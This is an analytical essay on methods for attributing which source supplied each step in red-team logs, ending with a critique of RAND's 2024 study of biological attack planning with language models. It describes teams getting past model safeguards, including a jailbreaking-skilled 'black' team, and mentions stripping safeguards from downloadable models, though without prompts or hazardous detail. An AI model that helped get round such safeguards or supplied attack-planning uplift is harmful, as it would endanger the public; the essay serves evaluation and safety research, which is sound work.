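Other researchers found less agreement with the Naranjo scale. Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, used it on real hospital cases, mostly involving children, and obtained kappas of 0.45 and 0.44. They designed a flowchart to replace it, which reached 0.48 on the 40 cases used to design it and 0.60 on 40 new ones. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, gave the flowchart to four specialists in Cape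 Town who had no part in creating it, and the kappa was 0.27. The same four reached 0.61 with a World Health Organization system that relies much more on expert judgement.

All four Cape Town raters complained that the flowchart led them to "probable" when they thought a case was "definite". In three cases, both raters who used the flowchart said "probable" and both who used the looser system said "definite". Strict rules can therefore produce agreement on an answer that none of the graders believes. Naranjo and colleagues similarly noted that observers using their scale could agree with each other and all be wrong.

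In both studies, a main point of disagreement was whether something other than the drug could explain the reaction. Naranjo's pharmacists were more likely than the physicians to answer that they did not know. In Cape Town, the odds that a rater would call another cause unlikely were five times higher for clinicians than for pharmacists.

### What carries over to a red-team log

Log reviewers will probably have the same trouble with alternatives, because they have to judge whether the team could have got the step somewhere else. The kappas of 0.10 to 0.50 for preventable deaths are a reasonable guess at how well graders would agree on whether a source was necessary. They should agree better on whether a source supplied a step, because a log contains the words of the reply and the plan and the time of each, while a hospital record is mostly what busy staff wrote down afterwards. A distinctive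 phrase that appears in both the reply and the plan is like a toxic blood level, the kind of evidence on which Arimone's experts agreed. Both guesses would need to be tested on real logs.

Doctors also have evidence that log reviewers lack. They can sometimes stop a drug and give it again, and a reaction that returns adds two points to the Naranjo score. A reviewer can replay a prompt but can't make Ana forget the answer and start again. Doctors can also consult earlier reports of reactions to the same drug, but a newly released model has no such reports.

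The Naranjo scale is poorly suited to assigning shared credit. When a patient takes several drugs, assessors score each one and treat the drug with the highest score as the most likely cause. If Ben suggested the straps and Model A supplied a sentence that made Ana confident enough to use them, a reviewer who followed this rule would credit only Ben or only Model A.

### What grader error does to a share

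How much grading mistakes change a total depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the proportion of the model's steps that a grader credits to the model. Specificity is the proportion of steps from other sources that the grader credits to other sources. Suppose both are 80% and the model supplied 20 of 100 steps. The grader correctly credits the model with 16 steps and wrongly credits it with 16 of the other 80. The model's reported share is 32%, and half of the steps credited to it came from other sources.

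| True share of steps from the model | Share the grader reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 100% | 80% |

Errors of this kind pull every result towards 50%. If an old model supplied 10% of the steps and its successor supplied 40%, the grader would report 26% and 44%, so a fourfold increase would look like less than a doubling.

If the two rates are known, a reviewer can undo the distortion:

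true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a reported share of 32%, this gives 0.12/0.6, or 20%. But small mistakes in the rates have large effects. If specificity is really 75%, the true share is 13%, and if it is 85%, the true share is 26%. Estimating the rates also requires logs with known answers. Researchers can make some by giving colleagues a harmless task and supplying each step from a source the researchers chose.

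An error rate of one in five is realistic. Two graders who are each right 80% of the time and err independently will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the steps, close to the 70% in the example of 50 steps. If the graders share a bias, such as a tendency to credit the model, they will agree more often without being more accurate.

Claims about a whole plan are less reliable than claims about one step. If a grader has an 80% chance of crediting each step correctly, the chance of getting all five steps of a plan right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For an 18-step plan, even a grader who is right 95% of the time on each step has only a 40% chance of getting them all right. These figures assume independent errors, but a grader who misreads one participant's habits may get several steps wrong together.

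Taking the majority verdict of three independent graders raises accuracy on each step from 80% to about 90%, and the chance of getting all five steps right from 33% to 58%. Adding graders helps much less if they share a bias.

### What graders know when they assign credit

Graders who know how a plan scored may look for an impressive source if it did well, or for something to blame if it failed. *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality* mentions "anecdotal concerns" that case outcomes drive peer review in American veterans' hospitals more than accepted practice does. This is weak evidence, but the precautions take little effort. The people who assign credit should finish before they see any scores, and should not be the people who scored the plans.

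Deleting telltale phrases, as Amazon's facilitators did, hides which study arm a finished plan came from, but a grader who reads the chats knows that the team had a model. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called blinding the assessors only a partial remedy, because participants still know which tools they have and may work differently as a result.

One way around the problem is to split the work. A research assistant copies out every passage that might have supplied a step, whether from a chat, a web page or a notebook, and rewrites each as a plain statement, such as "strap the beds together". Graders who don't know where the passages came from judge which ones contain the step. Someone with access to the log then checks the order of events. Because the rewriting removes evidence from matching wording, that person also has to compare the original texts.

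Graders with different training make different mistakes. The study of doctors and nurse practitioners found systematic differences between the two professions. A virologist might think that any novice could have found a step in every textbook, while an expert in language models might recognise a chatbot's style and credit the chatbot with content that the participant typed in first. Grading the wind step in the roof garden would need someone who knows about roofs and someone who has read a lot of chat transcripts. Individual graders also have habits. One of the Cape Town raters favoured "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely", whichever method they used.

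Ties to the participants are easier to avoid. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (2015), 67 doctors reviewed deaths only at hospitals they had no previous connection to. Each had a day of training, written guidance, a structured form and an expert to consult.

### Rules, second graders and "undetermined"

Written rules should settle the disputes that designers can foresee. For the roof garden, a rule might be that a source supplied a step if the log shows that the participant opened the source, and the detail that completes the step appears there before it appears in the participant's records or the plan. The rule should also state what to do when the wording came from one source and the idea from another. The Cape Town results are a reason to let graders override a rule if they write down why.

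Graders can practise on logs from outside the study until they agree well enough. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (2026), three drug-safety experts had to reach a kappa of 0.50 before they began, with no case on which all three gave different answers. They missed the target on their first five cases, discussed how to interpret the criteria, and reached 0.64 on five new ones. In the main study, their kappa was 0.76 across 337 judgements. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (2026) followed the same procedure and reached 0.75. It used the majority verdict, and a fourth expert decided any case on which the first three all differed. Both studies used their panels as the standard for testing automated graders.

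Discussion can also create agreement that exists only between the people who talked. Thirteen American physicians reviewed the records of patients with dangerous laboratory results, such as very low potassium, and judged how far medical care had caused those results. They rated the records alone, then discussed them in pairs and rated them again. Reliability rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between members of different pairs. Each pair had developed its own standard. A study should therefore calculate agreement from the ratings graders gave before they talked, and change the pairs often.

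Not every step needs a second grader. In the Dutch study, two people independently reviewed about a tenth of the records. For a red-team study, it would be sensible for two people to grade every critical step and a random sample of the others, because double-checking only the steps that look disputed would miss those on which a lone grader was confidently wrong. Paskov and colleagues had two people code each interview but chose not to calculate agreement, since their aim was to interpret what people had said. A study that publishes the percentage of steps a model supplied needs to calculate it.

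Some steps should end up as "undetermined". Without that option, graders have to guess, and they may guess in the direction of the study's hypothesis. The Cape Town raters called 13 of 96 judgements unassessable under the looser system and 7 of 96 with the flowchart. They agreed fairly well on which cases were unassessable under the looser system (0.77) but badly with the flowchart (0.29), so "undetermined" needs a definition too.

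"Undetermined" should not count as "not the model". On the Naranjo scale for adverse drug reactions, an unknown answer adds no points, and Gallagher and colleagues found that this pushed real reactions into lower categories. A report should give a range for the model's share. If graders credit 20 of 50 steps to a model and 22 to other sources, and leave 8 undetermined, the model supplied between 40% and 56% of the steps, before allowing for error.

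### Letting outsiders regrade the logs

The best check on a panel is another panel that had no part in the study, as the Cape Town test of the Liverpool flowchart shows. Outside panels can seldom check red-team studies, because the logs may contain hazardous details or commercial secrets. Mouton, Lucas and Guest printed only excerpts from four conversations, altered the prompts to conceal the method, and did not identify the models.

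Outside graders could read the logs inside a secure facility and take out only their labels. Paskov and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement to give researchers access to fixed versions of models. One of their interviewees said that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, though an evaluator's bargaining power depends on how much it relies on the developer. Even a developer that can release nothing else could publish a table like the one for the 50 steps, showing each grader's labels before any discussion, because the table contains no details of the plan.

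## Using language models to read long logs

Luca Righetti, who helped run the eight-week 2025 laboratory trial of 153 novices, asked in a post for METR how researchers could go through hundreds of pages and "notice where LLMs gave wrong advice".

Amazon's study of attack planning produced 6,829 conversations. At ten minutes each, one specialist would need about 1,140 hours to read them all once. Righetti thinks good staff are harder to find than money. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. A language model can read the Amazon conversations far faster, but it makes mistakes, and researchers have to find out how many.

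### From a long log to a corrected total

The first step is to split the log into episodes. An episode is everything a participant did about one question, from the first prompt or search until they put an answer in the plan or gave up. It has to include every kind of record. Ana's work on the growing mix used a chat, the load calculator and version 2 of the plan, so splitting the log by chat window would break up that episode. Each episode should also come with the notes participants wrote before the session, because the ten minutes of log around the wind step would not include Ben's note about the straps.

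The researchers then prompt a language model, the reader model, to label each episode with the source of the advice, whether the advice was correct, and whether the participant adopted it. For the roof garden, good labels would look like this:

| Advice | Source | Correct? | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing mix | Model A | Yes | Yes |
| Drip line and timer | Model B, from a charity's guide | Yes | Yes |
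| Tomatoes, courgettes and beans | Model A | No | No |
| Crops that are ready by late June | Seed company's calendar | Yes | Yes |
| Straps | Undetermined: Model A or Ben | Yes | Yes |

Righetti's question covers all wrong advice, but wrong advice does damage only when someone adopts it. Ana and Ben adopted no wrong advice, because Ana checked the crops.

The reader model should quote the log lines that support each label, so that a simple program can check that they exist in the log. Correctness is probably the hardest label to assign accurately, because the reader model may make the same factual errors as the model whose advice it is checking.

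Next, people code a sample of episodes without seeing the reader model's labels, and the researchers calculate kappa as they would for two human graders. The sample also lets them correct the totals. Suppose a log has 4,000 episodes, and the reader model marks 600 of them as wrong advice that the participant adopted. People check 100 of those 600 and confirm 70. They also check 100 of the other 3,400 and find 5 that the reader model missed. The corrected total is

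600 × 0.70 + 3,400 × 0.05 = 420 + 170 = 590

The total barely changes, but the list of episodes behind it changes a lot. About 180 of the 600 are false alarms, and about 170 real cases are missing. The second figure is very uncertain. Finding 5 missed cases in 100 unmarked episodes is compatible with a true rate from 1.6% to 11.3%, or between 56 and 384 missed cases. If people checked 400 unmarked episodes and found 20, the range would narrow to roughly 105 to 260. It therefore makes sense to spend more of the checking time on unmarked episodes.

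A reader model may also refuse to read some episodes. When Zhang and colleagues gave four models a long virology task, two refused most or all of the prompts. Refusals would remove the most sensitive episodes from the count, so people have to read those. Researchers can run a downloadable model inside a secure facility, which avoids sending hazardous logs to an outside company.

### What a model found in novices' notes

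Zhang and colleagues used a language model to code what their 57 novices wrote. Ten without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with technical backgrounds each stayed in one condition. Everyone kept notes, submitted a best guess every half hour, and wrote a reflection after each task. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about 3.4 times higher.

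The language model was not told which condition a text came from, but this was often clear from the notes, which mentioned Claude or Gemini. It worked from a codebook that defines each code and gives examples of what does and doesn't count. The "Verification" code, for instance, applies only if the participant checked an answer, not if they only expressed doubt. Other studies could copy this format.

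Of the novices with AI, 93.5% were coded as using it for research, 80.5% as asking it for a direct answer and 83.1% as trying to verify its output. These codes are good evidence that novices consulted the models, but they don't establish that a model supplied any particular answer, because the coding drew mainly on notes and reflections. The platform had logged nearly every query, but the analysis did not match the models' replies to the novices' answers.

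The "LLM refusal" code has an obvious problem. The language model applied it to 25% of participants with AI and 22% of those without it, who should have had no model to refuse them. The published codebook doesn't define the code. Some participants without AI may have broken the rules and used it, but the language model was probably counting something else as a refusal. If 22% is the false positive rate and the language model catches 80% of real refusals, the true rate among participants with AI is about 5%.

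The finding about safeguards has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The logged queries would be better evidence, because a novice who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty.

The estimated 37-point rise in major error correction also needs care, because the coder found at least one such correction for only 17% of participants with AI and 10% of those without. Zhang and colleagues warn that these participant-level figures aren't meant for comparing the two conditions. Even so, the mismatch suggests that the 37-point estimate depends heavily on the statistical model.

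#### Model-written answers

Answers from novices with AI were about 38 words longer and slightly less clear, and they contained more step-by-step lists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these answers often contained model-written text. They are probably right, but as with Ana's wind step, the wording doesn't show who had the idea. Style also can't show which of several models a novice used, but comparing the answers with the logged replies might.

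On most of the tests, models alone did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while novices with AI scored 0.25. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the best model scored 0.61 and the novices 0.42. The novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, scoring 0.28 against the best model's 0.21. They also narrowly beat the models' average on a test about human pathogens.

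When a model alone beats a person using it, good advice was available but the person's answer didn't reflect it. The person may have asked the wrong question, used a weaker model or rejected a correct reply. The half-hourly guesses could help distinguish these causes, because a reader model could find each point where a guess changed and look at the chat just before it. One novice wrote that Claude and Gemini had contradicted each other on a laboratory question, so outside research was needed. In a case like that, the source label should list both models and whatever settled the question.

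### Blame in the logs of AI agents

Software developers have a similar problem with systems made of several AI agents, each with its own role, such as planning, searching or writing code. When a task fails, they want to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution, and they have tested language models on it using hundreds of logs labelled by people. It differs from tracing a red team's plan because it assigns blame for failures and because a software system's log can be nearly complete.

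*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gathered 1,642 runs and sorted their failures into 14 kinds. Experts using these categories agreed well with one another (kappa 0.88). A language model given worked examples in its prompt agreed with the experts almost as closely (0.77), but without the examples the kappa was only 0.58, so it is worth including examples in a reader model's instructions. The labels give the kind of failure in a run but not the step where it happened.

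The other collection, Who&When, labels the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failed runs. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the originally reported accuracy in identifying the decisive step was 25.5% on one part of the collection and 8.8% on the other. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that newer models do much better. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

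| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Every percentage for the long logs is a multiple of 1/28, so the test probably used 28 long logs, and small differences between models mean little. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since. But the gap between naming the agent and finding the step is too large and consistent to be due to chance. For Opus 5, it is 46 points on the long logs.

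Language models trace failures more accurately when the logs are more complete. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* and kept everything each agent received and produced. Their best method for reading the logs identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the method rerun parts of the task raised step accuracy only to 33%. This is a reason for a red-team study to give the model reading its logs the participants' prompts and any pages a model retrieved, since the replies alone leave out much of the evidence.

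### Why the step is harder to find than the agent

Reader models name the right agent more often than the right step partly because there are fewer agents than steps to choose from. A random guess would pick the right step in a 29-step log about 3% of the time, and the right agent in a four-agent system 25% of the time. An agent usually acts several times, so a reader model can also pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

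Which step counts as decisive also depends on the rule used. Suppose Ana had put Model A's tomatoes into the plan, and Ben, whose job was to check the final version, had let them through. The error started in Model A's reply, entered the plan when Ana copied it, and became obvious when the graders marked the crops as wrong. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) separates stages like these and examines whether a log contains enough information to tell them apart. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the decisive step is Ben's missed check, because until then the team could still have fixed the plan. A grader who wanted the origin of the error would choose Model A's reply.

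People disagree about steps too. Before discussion, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who read 289 logs disagreed about which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that models score low partly because tests allow only one right answer. When the researchers ran the models several times, the various answers closely matched the experts' different views. They therefore keep every step that any expert marked and rank the steps by how many experts marked each one. Reviewers of a red-team log could rank the sources of a disputed step in the same way.

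Fine distinctions also take more reasoning across the log. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that models can sometimes recognise broad kinds of failure but have trouble judging whether a later reply repaired an earlier mistake. For example, a reader model that missed Ana's search would blame Model A for an error about the roof garden's crops that never reached the plan.

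Naming the source of a step in a red-team plan is roughly like naming the agent, and finding the reply that supplied it is like finding the step. An automated count of the steps each source supplied is therefore likely to be more reliable than an automated list of decisive replies, but a developer needs the list to decide what to block.

### Surface cues and fluent text

A reader model can score well on a test without checking anything. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to Who&When, has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting an error. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting program on runs from two of the systems in that dataset. The program processed each step without the task or the other steps, so it couldn't check an error against anything. It still found the injected error in 100% of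 the runs from one system and 95% from the other. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of the runs from the first system when reading whole logs.

Injecting the errors evidently left marks in the text. In the first system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped after the error. Small language models that Xu and Gao trained on these logs scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, these models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without that training lost at most 9.

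Errors that agents make on their own differ from injected ones. In another collection, the word-counting approach found 66% of injected errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of injected errors and 55% of natural ones. Red-team logs in which researchers have planted the source of each step could have the same problem. A reader model tuned on them might learn whatever distinguishes planted steps from real ones, so it should also have to pass a test on ordinary logs that people have labeled.

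A reader model might also give a polished chatbot reply more credit than a participant's rough note, since Xu and Gao cite earlier work in which surface features swayed language models acting as judges. In one of their own tests, rewording the faulty step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by only 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. This is mildly reassuring, but the test concerned blame rather than credit, and the rewording did not make a clumsy text fluent. To test credit, researchers could rewrite Model A's reply as a rough note and Ben's note as a tidy paragraph, keep the times and content the same, and run the reader model again. If the credit changes, the labels depend partly on style.

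A reader model might also favour replies from its own developer's models. To test for this, researchers can remove the models' names from the log, have reader models from two or three companies label the same episodes, and compare how much credit each reader gives to each company's model, with human codes as the reference. Favouritism would show up as a reader giving its own developer's replies more credit than the human coders and the other readers do. Some disagreement between readers is normal. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that models given the same inputs and definitions could still disagree about the details of blame.

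*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that adding reader models does not make the labels reliable, and recommends storing the automated proposal separately from the attribution that a person signs. A reader model's stated confidence can help people decide which proposals to read first. In *VERSE* (2026), an automated reader correctly named the type of fault in 62% of 1,354 runs with one injected fault, and the exact step in 37%. It was 95% accurate on the 45% of cases where it was most confident. That accuracy must refer to the type of fault, because 95% of 45% is about 43%, which is more than the 37% of steps it got right. On 208 failed runs that people had annotated, its first choice matched a step they had marked only 23% of the time, against 10% for a random guess. High confidence about who supplied a step therefore doesn't remove the need to check which reply it came from.

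## The 2024 RAND study of attack plans

RAND's 2024 study of biological attack planning had only 15 teams, so staff were able to review all the chat logs. They also held debriefs with the teams and used both sources to explain the scores. This answered some questions but left others open.

The study tested models from the summer of 2023, so its result is now dated. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a later RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reported that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a laboratory procedure chosen as a test case. They also warned that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. Their evidence came from their own conversations with the models, so it concerns what a model can supply, not whether a team would need it.

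RAND's study had a comparison group, unlike its best-known predecessor, a 2023 classroom exercise. In that exercise, groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, but no group worked with the internet alone, as Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*.

### Twelve teams and four scenarios

The main comparison involved 12 teams of three. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to working with language models. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. The four scenarios cast the teams as a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, or a private military company. Of the three teams on each scenario, one had only the internet, and the other two also had a model, which RAND called LLM A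 for one team and LLM B for the other. (These are not the Model A and Model B of the roof garden.) No team could use the dark web, printed material or sources in languages other than English.

Three extra teams, all with access to a language model, worked on scenario 3. Two "crimson" teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. A "black" team knew a great deal about language models, including how to get around their safeguards, but had no background in biology or operations.

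RAND did not name either model, to avoid misleading readers about how risky a particular product was. Gupta and colleagues describe the study as a test of GPT-4, but nothing in RAND's report supports that. Because the models are unnamed, nobody outside the project can replay a prompt on the same model.

RAND combined the specialists' scores for each plan's biology (B) and operations (O) into a single viability score:

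viability = √(B × O)

This is a geometric mean, which penalises uneven plans. A plan that scores 3 on both halves gets 3.0, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2. The penalty makes sense because an attack needs both halves to work.

### The scores

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30 on the nine-point scale, 0.22 lower than the four internet-only teams, which averaged 3.52 (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 lower (p = 0.25).

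The study's 12 scores are weak evidence that the models had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. It would probably take closer to 15 to 20 times as many, because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size.

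A single team could also shift the result. The internet-only team on scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and RAND suspects that it underperformed. Without scenario 4, the teams with a model trail the internet-only teams by 0.57 points instead of 0.22.

None of the plans was good enough to serve as a basis for an effective attack. But RAND claimed more than the data supported when it stated in its press release that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024) objected to this statement in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* because the study had tested only planning.

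### What the teams thought of their models

The table shows each team's opinion of its model, from RAND's debriefs, next to its score. The last column compares the team with the internet-only team on the same scenario.

| Scenario | Model | The team's opinion | Viability | Against internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLM A | Saved time, but had nothing that wasn't in the literature | 2.87 | −0.34 |
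| 2 | LLM A | The internet worked better | 5.11 | +0.79 |
| 3 | LLM A | Hard to use even as a research assistant, so the team defaulted to Google | 2.37 | −1.20 |
| 4 | LLM A | Refused a lot, but gave a decent amount of information | 4.22 | +1.23 |
| 1 | LLM B | Gave the team the information it needed | 1.98 | −1.23 |
| 2 | LLM B | Strong answers, sometimes after four or five attempts | 3.24 | −1.08 |
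| 3 | LLM B | Very forthcoming, but needed more checking as time went on | 3.24 | −0.33 |
| 4 | LLM B | Inconsistent, and may have slowed the team down | 3.37 | +0.38 |

The LLM B team on scenario 1 was pleased with its model and had the lowest score of the 12. The only LLM B team to beat its internet-only counterpart thought the model might have slowed it down. The highest-scoring team of the 12 had found the internet more useful than LLM A.

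The table suggests that a team's satisfaction with a model is no substitute for checking what the model contributed. Teams that trusted a model may have checked less, while teams that distrusted it may have read more for themselves, but eight teams are too few to establish that, and the scenario 4 teams had a weak opponent.

### LLM A and the refusals

LLM A's teams scored about the same as the internet-only teams. This could be because the model was roughly as useful as a search engine, or because it was so unhelpful that its users went back to a search engine and did the work there.

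In this case the logs could separate the two. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users turned to the internet instead. Most of the LLM A teams reported the same in their debriefs, especially about biology. This is the most secure of RAND's log findings, because two readers would seldom disagree about whether the model had refused.

If LLM A's users got little help because it kept refusing, the null result reflects the model's safeguards at least as much as its knowledge. Mouton and colleagues instead conclude that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of the time. In the comments on Lizka's 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, Chris Leong doubted that the result would apply to a downloadable model, since a team could probably strip out its safeguards. RAND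 acknowledges that it did not test models without guardrails.

Teams using a model outscored the internet-only teams in one of four comparisons, which covered two models and the operations and biology halves of the plan. LLM A's teams scored 0.88 points higher on operations (p = 0.14), scoring higher in three scenarios and tying in the fourth, but 0.50 points lower on biology (p = 0.68). RAND found no conclusive evidence in the chats that the operations advantage came from anything the teams had learned from LLM A, and suggests that it may be chance.

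Another explanation is that the refusals redirected the teams' effort. The LLM A team on scenario 3 had the lowest biology score of all 15 teams (1.25) but a good operations score (4.50), and RAND thinks it may have concentrated on operations at the expense of biology. The LLM A team on scenario 2 found a way around some of the hardest biology and focused on operations, where it beat its internet-only counterpart by 1.5 points. If refusals on biology pushed these teams towards operations, LLM A changed their plans without supplying content, and searching the chats for useful answers would miss that effect.

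Reviewers could use time-stamped logs to check whether teams switched to operations soon after a run of refusals, and whether the internet-only teams divided their hours differently. RAND does not report figures on either.

### Two explanations for LLM B

LLM B answered more readily, but its teams did worse. RAND offers two main explanations. The model may have given the teams wrong information that they didn't check against reliable sources. Or the teams may have checked it and lost time doing so, on top of the time they spent getting past the safeguards and collecting useful answers that arrived in small pieces. RAND says it cannot determine the cause from its data.

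If unchecked errors lowered the scores of LLM B's teams, their plans should contain mistakes that also appear in LLM B's replies, with no search between the reply and the plan. If checking the replies took too much time, long stretches of searching should follow them, and the plans should be thin or unfinished in places. LLM B's teams scored 1.00 points lower than the internet-only teams on biology and 0.25 lower on operations, which would fit either explanation.

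This was hard to pursue because each specialist gave one number for the biology or operations of a whole plan, so the scores don't identify the steps that went wrong. Walsh makes a similar complaint and suggests that systematically comparing the plans' contents could help people decide what to guard against. RAND recommended dividing the criteria more finely. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues had specialists separately score the accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success of each element of a plan. Scoring RAND's plans this way would at least have narrowed the search for LLM B's errors.

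Some teams tried working with the model continuously, but most ended up dividing the work, giving some tasks to the model and keeping others. Logs from divided work are easier to trace, because a reviewer can start with the tasks given to the model and check whether those parts of the plan were the weak ones.

### Were the answers already public?

RAND's staff also read the chats for dangerous content. They called an output "unfortunate" if it was problematic or inappropriate, and "harmful" if it could substantially increase the risk that a malicious actor poses. They found unfortunate outputs but no harmful ones, and described four of the worst. For each, they pointed to similar material already public in sources such as a government health agency's website, academic journals or popular media.

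This is an availability check of the kind described earlier, with the usual weakness that the people searching already knew the answer. Its matches also vary in quality. One answer listed several options, and all but one were on the agency's website. For another answer, the cited evidence includes a page of Google Scholar search results. RAND notes that the model had reduced that task to simple steps with short explanations. Someone who finds the original papers still has to simplify them, which may be most of the difficulty for a novice.

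RAND defines a meaningful advantage as useful information that is not otherwise "readily accessible". The check is good evidence that the information was accessible, but whether it was readily accessible depends on who is looking. A better test would have been to look for the same material in the plans or search records of the four teams that had spent up to seven weeks searching with only the internet. Finding it there would be much stronger evidence that it was readily accessible, but RAND reports no such comparison.

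### The black team

RAND added the black team after noticing that other teams were struggling to get useful help from the models. It gave the team LLM B, and the team produced the best plan of all 15, scoring 5.50 for biology, 5.00 for operations and 5.24 overall.

After reading the chat logs and talking to the team that wrote the best plan, RAND's staff concluded that the team's skill at jailbreaking had made no difference, although it had got past the safeguards and the scores alone would suggest uplift. They credited the biology in the plan mainly to careful reading of published papers during the exercise. For operations, they found that the team had not relied on the model for the information behind its central tactics.

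The claim about tactics is easier to accept, because any tactics the model supplied should appear in its replies, which RAND's staff could check. The claim about biology is broader, since it attributes the plan's quality to the papers rather than to the model. The team had no background in biology, yet RAND calls its interpretation of a specialist literature adept. People who are very good with chatbots might well ask one to explain a paper they were struggling with. RAND doesn't say whether the team did that, or whether LLM B suggested any of the papers. If either happened, the papers could still have supplied the content, but the team could have needed the model to find or understand them.

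Commenters on Lizka's post offered other explanations. Jeff Kaufman suggested that people who are good at jailbreaking may also be good at thinking creatively about causing harm, or that the score was just chance in who ended up on which team. Lizka called the result more or less an anecdote because it came from one team. An internet-only team with similar skills would have helped distinguish between these explanations, but the study didn't have one.

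This score calls for some caution because only four specialists judged the plan, without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores. Even half a point lower, it would be well ahead of every other team's score on scenario 3, the best of which was 3.57, unless those four specialists were also the lenient half of the panel.

#### Adding the extra teams to the average

RAND's main comparison leaves out the three extra teams. Including them changes the average for the teams with a model:

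| Teams with a model | Number of teams | Mean viability | Against internet only (3.52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 |
| With the black team | 9 | 3.52 | about 0 |
| With all three extra teams | 11 | 3.18 | −0.34 |
| With all three, one score corrected | 11 | 3.25 | −0.28 |

The correction is to one crimson team's viability score, which RAND lists as 1.25. The team's biology score of 3.00 and operations score of 1.25 give √(3.00 × 1.25), or 1.94. Somebody seems to have entered the operations score as the viability score. The team ranks last of the 15 with either score.

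RAND was right to leave the extra teams out. It had picked their members for unusual backgrounds, put them all on one scenario and given them all a model, so they have no internet-only counterparts. The crimson teams did badly, but Mouton and colleagues concede that they can't say how much worse those teams would have done without a model. The table does show that the average is fragile, because adding one plan by a team of three erases the gap between the arms.

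The extra teams also support RAND's view that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. The three teams that worked on scenario 3 with LLM B scored 1.94, 3.24 and 5.24. This 3.3-point spread is 15 times the gap between the arms, though with one team of each kind, some of it is surely due to luck.

### Do the logs support the null result?

Mouton and colleagues say they examined the logs partly to validate their conclusions from the scores, and that the logs also showed no meaningful help from the models. Agreement between two independent kinds of evidence would support the null result much more strongly than a p-value from 12 teams does.

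The scores and the log findings were not independent, because the same team analysed the scores and interpreted the logs. RAND's report gives no coding rule for what counts as meaningful help and no figure for agreement between the people who read the logs, and it doesn't indicate that they were unaware of the scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that studies of this kind involve many analytic choices that readers can't see, and recommends specifying those choices in advance and reporting them openly. The field had no such standards when RAND's staff did the work in 2023, but readers of the report still have to take the log findings largely on trust.

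RAND's staff left two questions open, which counts in their favour, because people determined to confirm the scores could easily have picked an explanation for LLM B's results. But every firm conclusion the staff drew from the logs suggests that the models added little: LLM A refused, the worst outputs were already public, and the black team owed its success to papers. All three may be true, but without a rule for interpreting the logs, an outsider can't tell whether a reader who expected the models to help would have reached the same conclusions.

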